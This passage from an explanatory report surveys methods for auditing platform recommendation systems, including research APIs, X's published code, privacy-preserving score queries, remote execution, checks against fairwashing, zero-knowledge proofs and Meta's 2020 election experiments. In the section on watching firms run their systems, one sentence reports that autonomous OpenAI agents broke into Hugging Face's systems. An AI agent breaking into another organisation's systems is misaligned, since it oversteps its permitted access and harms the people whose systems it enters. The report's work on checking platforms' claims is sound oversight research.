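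Neither interface covers livestreams or Instagram Stories, which normally disappear after a day. The automated accounts did not record these formats either, so the gap may be wider than measured.

### When platforms withdraw access

Researchers can document a faulty interface and work around some of its errors, but they can do little when a platform closes it. In 2016 Facebook bought CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how public posts spread. Journalists and academics often used it to see which posts were doing well on Facebook. Meta shut it down on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, and offered the Content Library as its replacement. The library has view counts for posts, which CrowdTangle lacked, but most newsrooms cannot use it.

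In 2023 Twitter, under Musk's ownership, replaced free academic access with paid packages that few university projects could afford. Academics had been able to collect up to 10 million posts a month for free. Wired reported that March that the cheapest of the new packages for large-scale users cost $42,000 a month for 50 million posts. A study that had followed the platform for years could not simply continue with a smaller sample, because its later results would no longer be comparable with its earlier ones.

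A platform can do this kind of damage without disliking a particular study. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *The Problem with TikTok's New Researcher API Is Not TikTok* traces the difficulty to a system in which researchers depend on whatever data companies volunteer. EU law has since made some access compulsory, but companies still resist. Pierri and colleagues met representatives of several platforms who were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platforms test them.

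### What X's published code shows

A platform can also hand over code instead of data. Anyone can read published code without an application or a quota, and unlike a file of posts, it can show how a ranking system works. X published much of its recommendation code in March 2023 and a major update in September 2025. Musk said in 2023 that anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see.

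Bekavac and Mayer tested that promise in the code audit that found 13 dead ends. The published code runs to about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so they listed the features that X had described as active or new, such as its use of the company's language model, Grok. Starting from the code that assembles the For You timeline, they traced each feature back towards its source. At each step they checked whether the timeline could reach the code and set aside any it could not. They used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and follow references between files, and checked every claim about the code themselves.

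They sorted each component by how much an outsider could learn about it:

- If a component is fully inspectable, both its logic and its settings are public. One example is the rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old.
- If it is parameter-dependent, the logic is public but X sets the working values elsewhere.
- If it is interface-only, the code calls an outside model or service and receives an answer, but does not contain the model.
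- If it is opaque, the code only mentions its name.

For example, X might show a paying user's reply to someone who does not follow that user. The reply passes the 48-hour rule, which anyone can verify. An outside model called Navi then predicts how likely the viewer is to like it, answer it or react in each of 13 other ways. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. It then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the score.

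An outsider can follow this procedure but cannot calculate the score. The release omits Navi, and all 30 published weights are set to zero because X fills in the real values when the system runs. The two multipliers of 0.75 are also only defaults. The code shows that X can reward replies, for example, but not whether it values a reply more than a like.

The code's history reveals more about paid accounts. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of blue-checkmark subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 timeline no longer applies these boosts, but its ranking model takes the author's checkmark status as an input. Paying may therefore still affect a post's reach, though the code does not show how much or in which direction.

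Grok has made the system harder to inspect. When X switches the feature on, Grok labels posts as spam, violent or low quality, among other things, and the code can use these labels to filter or rank posts. The release omits Grok's instructions and its definitions of the labels. One label records a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for measurement, and nothing in the release contradicts this. But the code can also log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received, and outsiders cannot see what X does with those logs.

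Bekavac and Mayer checked for unreachable code and found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the 2025 timeline no longer uses. One of these settings had let posts by verified authors reach strangers without a like or follow from anyone in those strangers' networks. A reader who skipped the check could have reported this as a current privilege of verified authors.

The audit's conclusions apply to the published code and not necessarily to the service, because outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Musk said in 2023 that the company would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, yet the public copy has had only two substantial updates. The audit does not cover the rewritten version that X released in a separate repository in January 2026.

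Published code is most useful for helping auditors make precise requests. For example, to find out how much a checkmark affects a post's ranking, an auditor would need X to run its ranking model on the same posts twice, once with the checkmark and once without.

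## Letting auditors query the ranking system itself

Imana and colleagues have designed an interface that lets auditors query a platform's relevance estimator. An auditor sends the platform a post or an advertisement, along with lists of users from different demographic groups. The estimator scores the item for each user, and the auditor receives a summary of each group's scores. The auditor never sees the code, the training data or any one person's score.

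### Why scores are better evidence than views

Platforms use relevance scores to choose ads as well as posts. For ads, they hold an automated auction and adjust each bid by the ad's predicted relevance, so the highest bidder can lose.

The auction is one reason counts of views can mislead. Suppose, to simplify, that an ad's value in the auction is the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. An employer bids $1, and the platform predicts a 4% chance of a click for both Maria and John, so the job ad is worth 4 cents for each. A cosmetics company's ad is worth 5 cents for Maria, while no rival ad is worth more than 3 cents for John, so John sees the job ad and Maria doesn't, even though the relevance estimator gave them the same score.

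Outsiders need some ingenuity to cancel out such effects. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, the same three researchers ran two ads for delivery drivers at the same time and to the same audience. One was for Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and the other was for Instacart, where more than half were women. The jobs needed similar qualifications, and both ads faced the same rival bidders. On Facebook, men still made up a larger share of the people shown the Domino's ad than of those shown the Instacart ad. The researchers found no significant difference on LinkedIn.

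This method needs a suitable pair of employers for every kind of job, and it shows only how a platform treats one ad relative to another. With scores, the auditor can test a single ad. The platform calculates a score for everyone on the list, whether or not they are online, without running an auction, and it holds constant inputs that vary from moment to moment, such as the time of day. Any difference in scores between the groups then comes from what the platform has recorded about their members.

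Scores do not entirely replace counts of views. In the example above, an audit of scores would correctly find that the relevance estimator was not at fault, but Maria would still miss the job ad. An auditor needs the views to find out whether women see fewer job ads and the scores to find out whether the relevance estimator is responsible.

### The audit step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether LinkedIn rates an engineering job as less relevant to women than to equally qualified men.

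1. The auditor uploads the job ad with a list of women and a list of men. The auditor can recruit volunteers, who can consent and state their qualifications, or ask the platform for a random sample of users who have disclosed their gender. Volunteers may differ from typical users, but a sample from the platform gives it another point of control.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each person and counts how many people in each group received each score.
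3. The platform adds random noise to the counts, to protect the people on the lists, and returns them to the auditor.
4. The auditor compares the two groups, using whatever measure of fairness suits the question.

Platforms already have much of what the first step requires, because they let advertisers upload lists of customers. But these tools are not accurate enough for an audit. In the 2021 study, only about 12% of the names the researchers uploaded matched a LinkedIn account. Imana and colleagues suggest that auditors upload account names instead.

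### Differential privacy

Even a table of counts can reveal something about one person. Suppose an auditor submits an ad for disability insurance with a list of 500 users, then repeats the query with one more user, Ana, added to the list. If the count for the highest score rises from 40 to 41, the auditor learns that the platform rates the ad as highly relevant to Ana, which suggests that she may be disabled or caring for someone who is.

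Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from such a comparison. Take two lists, D₁ and D₂, that are identical except that one of them includes one extra person. Let M be a procedure that turns a list into a published result, with some randomness. M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) is in S]

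and the same holds with the two lists swapped. Ana's presence can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.72 when ε is 1, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

Imana and colleagues meet this condition with a standard method, the Laplace mechanism. The platform adds a random number r to each count, drawn from a distribution with density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|r|). The number is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is 1/ε, or one person when ε is 1 and ten people when ε is 0.1. Adding Ana to the list raises one count by one, which shifts the distribution of the reported count by one. This shift changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, the limit the definition sets.

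With ε at 0.1, the auditor in the example might see a count of 47 before adding Ana and 33 afterwards, and would learn almost nothing about her. But each further query about the same people reveals a little more. The values of ε add up, so an auditor with a total "privacy budget" of 1 could make ten queries at 0.1 each. Imana and colleagues leave open how auditors should divide a budget and how often a platform should renew it.

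### How many people the audit needs

Noise makes the counts less accurate, so the auditor needs more people. Imana and colleagues worked out how many more for one measure of fairness, equality of opportunity. In their version, qualified people in every group must be equally likely to receive each relevance score, so the auditor counts only people qualified for the job.

Let A be the number of groups, Y the number of possible scores, α the largest gap between groups that the auditor will tolerate, and δ the accepted risk of error. Each group must contain at least n qualified people, where

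n = (2/α²) × ln(2AY/δ) without noise

n = (8/α²) × ln(3AY/δ) with noise, provided that ε is greater than α/2.

The derivation of the first formula starts with the share of each group that receives each score. If every measured share is within α/2 of its true value, the measured gap between any two groups is within α of the true gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that sampling error in a given share exceeds α/2 is at most 2e^(−nα²/2). There are A × Y shares, so the chance that any of them has an error that large is at most 2AYe^(−nα²/2). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for n gives the formula.

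Both sampling error and noise can make a measured share wrong, so Imana and colleagues allow each half the margin, or α/4. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin for sampling error multiplies the sample by four. The chance that sampling error exceeds α/4 is at most 2e^(−nα²/8), and the condition on ε keeps the chance that the noise exceeds α/4 below e^(−nα²/8). These bounds add up to 3e^(−nα²/8), which is where the 3 inside the logarithm comes from.

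The cost of privacy is the ratio of the two sample sizes:

4 × ln(3AY/δ) / ln(2AY/δ)

This ratio is at most 4 × ln 3 / ln 2, or about 6.34. It reaches that limit only if AY/δ is 1, which means one group, one possible score and no confidence in the result. For realistic audits it stays close to four.

### A worked example

Imana and colleagues give the example of a job ad audit that compares two groups, with scores from 1 to 100, a tolerated gap of 0.2 and 95% confidence. The auditor needs 450 qualified people in each group without noise and 1,879 with it, about 4.2 times as many. Earlier outside audits of social media platforms have used several thousand people, so a sample of this size is feasible. Halving the tolerated gap to 0.1 raises the requirement with noise to about 7,500 per group.

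Suppose 564 of the 1,879 men and 113 of the 1,879 women receive a score of 80. With ε at 1, the platform might add 2 to the men's count and subtract 1 from the women's, and return 566 and 112. The auditor divides each by 1,879 and gets 30.1% and 6.0%. The gap of about 24 percentage points exceeds the tolerated 20, so the relevance estimator fails the test for this ad.

The noise hardly affected this result, which suggests that a fourfold increase in sample size is too pessimistic an estimate when ε is as large as 1. Most of the increase comes from reserving half the margin for noise that needs much less. If the auditor reserves about a sixth of the margin, the same reasoning gives roughly 650 people per group.

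A more serious problem is that the test compares the groups at one score at a time. If the men's scores are spread evenly from 51 to 100 and the women's from 1 to 50, every man outranks every woman. But each score accounts for only 2% of one group and none of the other, so the gap is never more than 2 percentage points and the relevance estimator passes the test. Imana and colleagues also give a version for continuous scores, which compares the share of each group above a given score. In this example, that version would show a gap of 100 percentage points at a score of 50. Auditors would do better to use it for whole-number scores too.

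### What the design takes on trust

The auditor in this design chooses the question, the content and usually the people, but the platform still computes the scores. The platform could score the lists with a different model from the one it uses for real users, or misreport the results. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the platform is a strong assumption, and leave technical checks on the returned scores to future work.

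They give several reasons for accepting the assumption. A platform that cheated in an audit required by law would risk severe penalties, as Volkswagen found when it broke emissions rules. Mistakes also damage a platform's reputation. Financial audits are useful even though some companies commit fraud. Platforms have also begun to offer researchers more access voluntarily.

These reasons make cheating less likely but do not rule out error. Imana and colleagues cite the faulty data that Facebook supplied through Social Science One as an example of the embarrassment that platforms want to avoid, but wanting to avoid embarrassment did not prevent that error. The law also did not stop Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests.

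The sample-size result assumes that the auditor can draw a random sample of users from each group, and equality of opportunity does not work as a measure of fairness if hardly anyone in one group is qualified. The design covers ordinary accounts but not those of politicians or influencers, nor features outside the feed, such as lists of trending topics. The researchers calculated the sample size only for job ads, so an audit of whether a feed favours one party's posts would need its own measure of fairness and sample size.

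Imana and colleagues published the design in 2023 without testing it on a platform, and no platform appears to have adopted it since. The closest arrangement they mention is Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, which requires an outside reviewer to check changes to the company's ad delivery.

### Running an auditor's code on hidden data

With an interface that returns relevance scores, an auditor can study only those scores. To study something else, such as which kinds of video a platform recommends most, the auditor would need another interface. Remote execution is more flexible because the auditor writes the program, which the firm then runs on data the auditor never sees.

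The non-profit OpenMined develops free software for this purpose, PySyft. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the process:

1. The firm loads the real data, such as a log of recommendations, onto a server that it controls. It also supplies mock data, which has the same structure but invented contents.
2. The auditor downloads the mock data and uses it to write and test a program.
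3. The auditor submits the program to the firm as a request to answer a particular question.
4. The firm reviews the program and approves or rejects it.
5. If the firm approves, the program runs on the real data, and the auditor can download the answer but nothing else.

TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment works similarly, except that researchers test their scripts on real public records. An auditor who tests on mock data is less likely to notice problems in the real data. A program that calculates an average will run without error on a log that is missing half the users. A careful auditor would first request basic checks, such as the number of users in each country, but the firm would have to approve those too.

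### Twitter's unfinished project

Twitter planned to use remote execution to let outsiders check its study of political amplification. In 2022, its machine-learning ethics team began working with OpenMined on a way for them to analyse the private records behind the study.

According to Twitter's *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML*, the partners would begin by reproducing the study's findings on a synthetic data set that resembled the real one. Success would have shown that the software worked, but it would have given no new evidence about Twitter's feed. Twitter hoped to offer the actual data later. *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* described the idea as something OpenMined was still testing.

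The project gained political support that September through the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments, technology companies and civil society groups against terrorist content online. New Zealand and France started the alliance after a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in 2019 and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. Its new Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes brought together New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter to fund and support OpenMined's tools. Vijaya Gadde, then Twitter's head of legal, policy and trust, told RNZ (2022) that the work could provide "a far more robust evidence base" for policy.

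Gadde was among the people Twitter dismissed after Musk took over the following month. In *What does Elon Musk’s Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?*, Luczak-Roesch (2022) wrote that everyone New Zealand had planned to work with was gone and that the project would probably come to nothing. That prediction seems to have been right for Twitter. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) mention a collaboration with Twitter among the initiative's pilots but report no findings from it.

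### The pilots at Dailymotion and LinkedIn

The initiative went ahead with other companies. By November 2023, OpenMined had installed its software at the French video site Dailymotion and at LinkedIn, and four outside researchers had used it to query the companies' records. OpenMined gives these figures in *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, an entry in a British government catalogue of auditing methods. One researcher first collected basic statistics from both companies so the others could plan their studies.

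At Dailymotion, the data linked each video's title and tags to a measure of how strongly the site's algorithm recommended it. The researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They sent Dailymotion their code and an explanation of the method, and the company reviewed both before letting the code run. Beers and Toner report that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. This result is reassuring, but an overall figure could hide a different pattern for some users, such as teenagers.

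LinkedIn's data set was much larger, with about 70 million rows. Each row recorded the post LinkedIn had ranked first in one user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy software. LinkedIn required the researchers to use that software, and its data managers set the privacy budget for each query. The researchers examined, among other things, how the algorithm distributed job postings from different industries.

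OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* also reports that LinkedIn's algorithm spread content more evenly than Dailymotion's, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations. A few videos often draw most of the audience, and a feed without any ranking might show a similar concentration, so this difference alone does not show that Dailymotion's algorithm is less fair.

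In both pilots the researchers queried records of what the algorithm had recommended, whereas Imana and colleagues want auditors to query the relevance estimator itself. A log like LinkedIn's does not show which posts the top post outranked, or by how much. If posts about nursing jobs rarely came first, the relevance estimator might have scored them low, or few employers might have posted them that month. In principle, an auditor could use remote execution to find out which, by submitting a program that calls the ranking model. The company would have to connect the model to the server and approve the program.

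The pilots are better evidence about the method than about the two companies' algorithms. They showed that outsiders could get useful answers from internal records without travelling to a secure site. Beers and Toner write that Dailymotion and the researchers avoided a lengthy legal review because the researchers never saw the data. But the praise for the software comes largely from people involved in making it. Jack Bandy and Dave Buckley, two of the four people who wrote the pilots' technical report, have also co-written articles for OpenMined. At the time of its catalogue entry, OpenMined wrote that companies still needed its help to run pilots on private data.

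### The firm's power to refuse

OpenMined argues in the same entry that its approach makes "truly independent third party audits" possible, because software protects the firm's data and the two sides need not rely on legal agreements. This is an overstatement, because the software removes a common reason for refusing an audit but the firm can still refuse. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment up to early 2025, the firm could approve or reject each research question.

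This power matters even if a firm rarely uses it, because researchers who expect a refusal may not propose awkward questions. The firm also reads the code before it runs, so it knows what the auditor is looking for and could tamper with the data first. OpenMined is developing ways to keep the auditor's code private, and Beers and Toner list safeguards against deleted logs and substituted models as future work.

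A firm that sets the privacy budget can also limit an audit without rejecting any requests. Halving the ε available for each query doubles the average noise in each count. The auditor can compensate with a larger sample, but in a pilot like LinkedIn's the firm decides how much data to load. A firm could therefore discourage detailed questions by setting a small budget and calling it a privacy measure. Strong privacy protection is often justified, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether privacy was the real reason.

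Beers and Toner conclude that better software is not enough and that legislation should require firms to cooperate with important studies they would rather decline.

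## Checking whether the platform's answers are true

A platform may give auditors answers that do not match how it treats its users, whether the auditors use a research API, a score interface or remote execution. Researchers call this fairwashing when the platform does it to appear fair. An auditor who has only the platform's answers cannot rule it out, because false answers can look just like those of a fair system, so the auditor needs something else to compare them with.

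Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, don't see a problem here. They argue that people may change their behaviour during an audit, whereas an algorithm's answers are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice. This is true if the auditor queries the same system that users do. If the platform builds a separate interface for auditors, someone has to check that it uses the same system.

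### Comparing the API with public pages

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, propose that auditors get most of their data from the platform's API and also scrape some of the pages that ordinary users see. The API supplies relevant data in bulk, but the platform knows that an auditor is asking. Scraping shows what users get, but it is slow, and the pages may lack information the auditor needs.

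The two sources rarely hold identical records, so the auditor needs a rule for predicting one from the other. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this rule a proxy. Let B be the scraped data and A the API's answers. The proxy φ(A, B) is the probability that an honest platform's API would return A, given that its pages show B. The auditor chooses a threshold ζ and treats the sources as inconsistent if

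φ(A, B) < ζ.

If a proxy is perfect, the platform can give only one honest answer. For example, if an API repackages what is on the page, a post with 500 likes on its page must also have 500 likes in the API. A poor proxy is no better than guessing, so it cannot reveal a false answer. Most real proxies fall somewhere in between.

Even with a perfect proxy, a mismatch does not show that the platform intended to deceive. TikTok's API has returned wrong view counts, apparently by accident. An auditor should repeat the comparison and ask for an explanation before accusing anyone.

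### Telling false answers from noise

With an imperfect proxy, some records won't match even if the platform is honest. In a revised version of their paper, *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, the same four researchers work out how many mismatches an auditor should tolerate.

Let p be the share of comparisons that agree when the platform is honest, and let q = 1 − p. The auditor makes N comparisons and counts I mismatches. For an honest platform, I follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability q. The auditor accepts a false-alarm risk α, often 5%, and finds the smallest number I₀ for which

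P(I ≤ I₀) ≥ 1 − α.

More than I₀ mismatches count as evidence of false answers.

Now suppose that a share γ of the API's answers is false. A mismatch appears if the answer is false and the proxy is right, or if the answer is true and the proxy is wrong. The probability of a mismatch therefore rises from q to

q_γ = γp + (1 − γ)q.

The chance of detection is the probability that a binomial count with N trials and probability q_γ exceeds I₀.

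The auditor has to estimate p from independent sources, such as a census. If the platform supplied p and overstated the noise, real mismatches would look normal.

### How many pages the auditor needs

Suppose an online marketplace approves some sellers for a "trusted" badge. Through its API, the marketplace reports approving 60% of men and 60% of women. On the public profiles, 60% of men have a badge but only 50% of women do. The auditor does not know about the difference yet, but wants to be able to detect a gap of that size.

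If the API overstates women's approval rate by 10 percentage points, at least 10% of its answers about women are false, so γ is 0.1. The API data will be a week older than the scraped pages. To measure the effect of this delay, the auditor scrapes some profiles twice, a week apart, and finds that 5% have gained or lost a badge. So q is 0.05 and p is 0.95. False answers would raise the mismatch rate from 5% to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14%.

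| Women's profiles compared | Mismatches expected if honest | Mismatches expected if 10% of answers are false | Alarm | False-alarm risk | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 7 | 6 or more | 3.8% | 72% |
| 100 | 5 | 14 | 10 or more | 2.8% | 91% |
| 200 | 10 | 28 | 16 or more | 4.4% | Over 99% |

About 100 profiles are enough for a 90% chance of detection. If badges never changed, a single mismatch would be decisive, and 29 profiles would give a 95% chance of finding one.

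The auditor needs more data if the API provides only totals, because there are no individual records to match. The auditor would then scrape a random sample of women's profiles and test whether their approval rate is below the 60% that the API reports. For a 5% false-alarm risk and a 90% chance of detection, the usual approximation gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 1.282 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / 0.1]²

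or about 210 women. The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the two error rates.

Finding no mismatches does not prove that all of the API's answers are true. It takes about 300 comparisons without a mismatch to rule out a false-answer rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, write that N queries without a violation typically imply a violation rate below 1/N, which is too optimistic. If 1% of answers were false, an auditor would still find no mismatches in 100 comparisons 37% of the time.

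### What the simulations found

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues first tested the method on an invented video platform with 1,000 creators. The platform secretly paid a third of them ten times as much per view as the others. It would pass the audit if the more popular of two creators earned more at least 80% of the time. The true figure was 77.6%, so it failed. But when its API gave false earnings for a fifth of the favoured creators, the platform appeared to pass.

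The simulated pages showed each video's views and pay rate, so the auditor could calculate what a creator had really earned. With about 200 queries in total, the auditor could estimate the platform's fairness to within 10 percentage points and still have a 96% chance of finding an inconsistency.

The revised paper uses a harder case, with US census data and an imperfect proxy. A model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and it gave women a positive result only 24% as often as men. Under a common US rule of thumb, that figure should be at least 80%. To meet the rule, the simulated API had to give false answers about roughly 32% of the women with negative results. The auditor guessed gender from first names and was right for 94.2% of people. Comparing 127 records, out of a budget of 750 queries, exposed the false answers 70% of the time.

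This is less than the almost certain detection that the formula predicts with those values, probably because the formula treats 32% as the share of false answers among all the records compared, when the false answers concerned only some of the women. Auditors who use the formula should therefore work out γ for the records they will compare, as in the marketplace example. Detection also depended on which answers were false, and ranged from 37% to 80% across four patterns.

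All these results assume that the auditor's bots see the same public pages as ordinary users. If the platform recognises the bots, it could show them special pages too. Scraped evidence may also be hard to use in court. Le Merrer and colleagues, using French law as their example, warn that a judge may reject results if the auditor had no right to use the data.

### Answers that users never see

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that if an API is necessary for an audit, the auditor cannot fully verify its answers. If the auditor could check every answer against public pages, those pages would already contain enough information for the whole audit, and the API would only save work.

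This limits the interface that Imana and colleagues designed, because users never see relevance scores. Volunteers could report whether higher-scored posts tend to appear higher in their feeds, but other parts of the ranking system also affect the order.

An imperfect proxy can still be good enough for some questions. In another test on census data, the auditor guessed gender correctly only 69% of the time and estimated the ratio of women's to men's positive results at 0.36, when the true figure was 0.25. Both figures were far below the 0.8 threshold, so the auditor reached the right verdict without the API.

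### Donated data, known answers and repeated queries

Scraping cannot easily show what a platform recommends to people with long histories on it. *Auditing Recommender Systems* describes an audit that used YouTube's API to check whether the site recommended videos by the terrorist group ISIS. The API could show which videos YouTube recommended after a given one, but not whether users with existing profiles would get the same recommendations.

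Data donated by users can fill this gap if the donors resemble other users and the platform treats both groups the same way. The form of the donation also matters, because a viewing history downloaded from the platform is still the platform's record, whereas a browser extension records what appeared on the screen.

Auditors can also ask the platform questions whose answers they already know. For a content-moderation system, they could collect posts that clearly do or do not break the rules. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) have the auditor flag a platform whose error rate on such a collection is too high. They prove that the collection must stay secret, because a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always appear both fair and honest. The method also assumes that an honest system would be fairly accurate. Otherwise, the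 auditor might mistake a bad model for a dishonest platform.

Another check is to repeat earlier queries and look for contradictions. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) explains that many such audits assume the platform will stay consistent with the answers it has already given. An auditor can then catch any change to those answers, but not changes to the platform's answers to other queries.

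Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. Let K be the number of people whose results the firm could change to widen the gap between two groups, B the number of people the auditor checks, and s the size of the larger group. In the worst case, the gap can grow after the audit by at least

(K − B) / s

whenever K is larger than B. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the firm approves half of each. The gap would widen if the firm approved the 500 rejected people in one group or rejected the 500 approved people in the other, so K is 1,000. An auditor who checks 200 people still leaves room for a gap of 80 percentage points.

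This calculation assumes the firm can change any result it likes. When Verma and colleagues used real data sets and ordinary models, the gap grew less than in the worst case, and checking more people reduced it further. But an auditor with a limited budget should not rely on repeated queries alone.

### Watching the firm run the system

Auditors who don't want to trust an interface can visit the firm and watch its staff run the system. The auditors of pymetrics, a hiring-software company, did this in a live demonstration. If auditors bring their own inputs, the firm has less opportunity to prepare. But auditors still have to assume that the system in the demonstration is the one users get.

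Firms can also restrict what visiting researchers examine. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the two sides agreed on seven questions in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

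When there is no second source, access to a model's internals can help auditors catch swapped answers, as it did in simulations by Goyal and colleagues. They measured how often their detector rated a swapped answer as more suspicious than a true one. With only the model's yes-or-no outputs, it did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Adding the model's raw scores raised the average by 8 percentage points, and adding its internal layers raised it by about another 11, to roughly 69%, which is still far from reliable.

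### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the firm. The firm first publishes a commitment to its model, which is a short code. Nobody can read the model from the code, and the firm cannot later pass off a different model as the committed one. The firm then answers the auditor's question and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the model, that the committed model produced the answer.

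Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZkAudit that works in two stages:

1. The firm commits to its training data and its finished model, and proves that training on those data produced that model.
2. The auditor chooses a calculation, such as where a recommender system ranks a certain post. The firm runs it on the committed model or data and publishes the result with a proof.

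Anyone can check a proof in about 10 milliseconds, but producing one takes much longer. For a small film recommender, proving one training step on a single example took between 3 and 24 seconds, depending on numerical precision. At cloud-computing rates, estimating a film's place in the ranking to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while estimating it to within 1 point cost $10.59. An audit that required training the recommender twice, to see how a change would affect its recommendations, cost $8,456.

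These costs are small for an occasional audit but would be large if a platform had to prove every answer it gives. At about 0.07 cents per sample, proving 1,000 scores a day for each of 100 million users would cost about $70 million a day, even with this small model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits, and checking only a sample of the computations when a system handles a constant stream of requests.

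A proof about the committed model does not show that the platform uses that model for its users. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy in which the platform gives users a proof with each answer, and users check the proof against the commitment from the audit. If the platform proves only a sample of its answers, it must not know in advance which ones it will have to prove.

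Even then, a model that passed the audit may behave badly in use. Luck and colleagues showed that a model could score over 99% on test data its maker had seen in advance but below 30% on new data of the same kind, even though every proof was valid. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. They propose that the firm commit to its model first and that the auditor then test it on fresh data.

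The proofs also do not establish that the data are true. ZkAudit can show that a model was trained on a certain data set, but not whether anyone had tampered with the data beforehand. A proof that a feed scored a user's record correctly would not show that the record was accurate. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which some firms would want to keep secret.

Research on proofs of training is only beginning to produce prototypes, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Recent work, including *zkLLMPoT*, aims to extend these proofs to large language models. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write in their revised paper that regulation does not yet provide for zero-knowledge proofs. They want regulators to guarantee auditors access to the pages users see as well as to the API.

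## Experiments designed by academics and run by Meta

In 2020 Meta ran a series of experiments, designed by outside academics, on its users. The academics relied on agreed rules, research plans written before the results came in, and an independent observer who watched both sides work. They had no cryptographic proof that the company did the computations correctly.

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study examined whether the two platforms changed what Americans saw, knew and believed during that year's presidential campaign. The team planned 17 papers. The first four appeared in July 2023, and another came out in July 2026.

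### How the two sides shared control

Gary King and Nate Persily, the founders of Social Science One, recommended professors Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University to Meta to lead the academic side. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 more researchers. Meta kept several powers, although *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* (Annenberg School for Communication) describes the academics' access as unconditional.

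Meta paid for the study, according to Michael Wagner, the University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who served as the project's observer. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics took no money from the company and used their institutions' resources to hire research assistants and their own public-relations firm.

Refusing Meta's money made the academics on the 2020 team more independent of the company, but it also meant they did not get the raw data. Academics who work with a platform often become its temporary employees, which lets them handle user records. The 2020 team could check the analysis code and ask Meta's researchers to try variations while sharing a screen, but it lost some of its ability to check Meta's work because it never had individual users' data on its own computers.

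They also preregistered the studies, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before the experiments began. Preregistration makes it harder to try many analyses and publish only the most convenient one.

The academics had the final say on methods, interpretation and wording, and every paper had an academic as its lead author. Meta could object if a paper threatened users' privacy or broke a legal obligation. According to University College Dublin, Meta had no right to approve the findings before publication, although the paper on chronological feeds had 12 Meta employees among its co-authors. The rules also kept the results from Meta staff outside the research team, and the company's leaders were supposed to see the first four papers only a few weeks before everyone else.

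Meta also had a veto over the treatments. Some academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarization or helped people recognise false claims, but the company would not allow this. The team could remove or weaken parts of the existing platform, so its experiments show the effects of those changes but not whether a better-designed feed would have done some good.

### Changing what people saw

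Meta advertised the study at the top of users' feeds. Of the 14.6 million Facebook users who saw the invitation, 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to take part. They were unusually heavy users. Even those whose feeds stayed the same spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user in the United States. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble the wider population of users, but weighting can correct only for measured traits.

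Participants answered up to five surveys, and the changes to their feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The project eventually published at least six experiments:

| Change | Duration | Effect on what people saw or did | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Three months | Less time on the platforms; more untrustworthy but less uncivil content on Facebook | None detected |
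| No reshared posts | Three months | Less political news | None detected |
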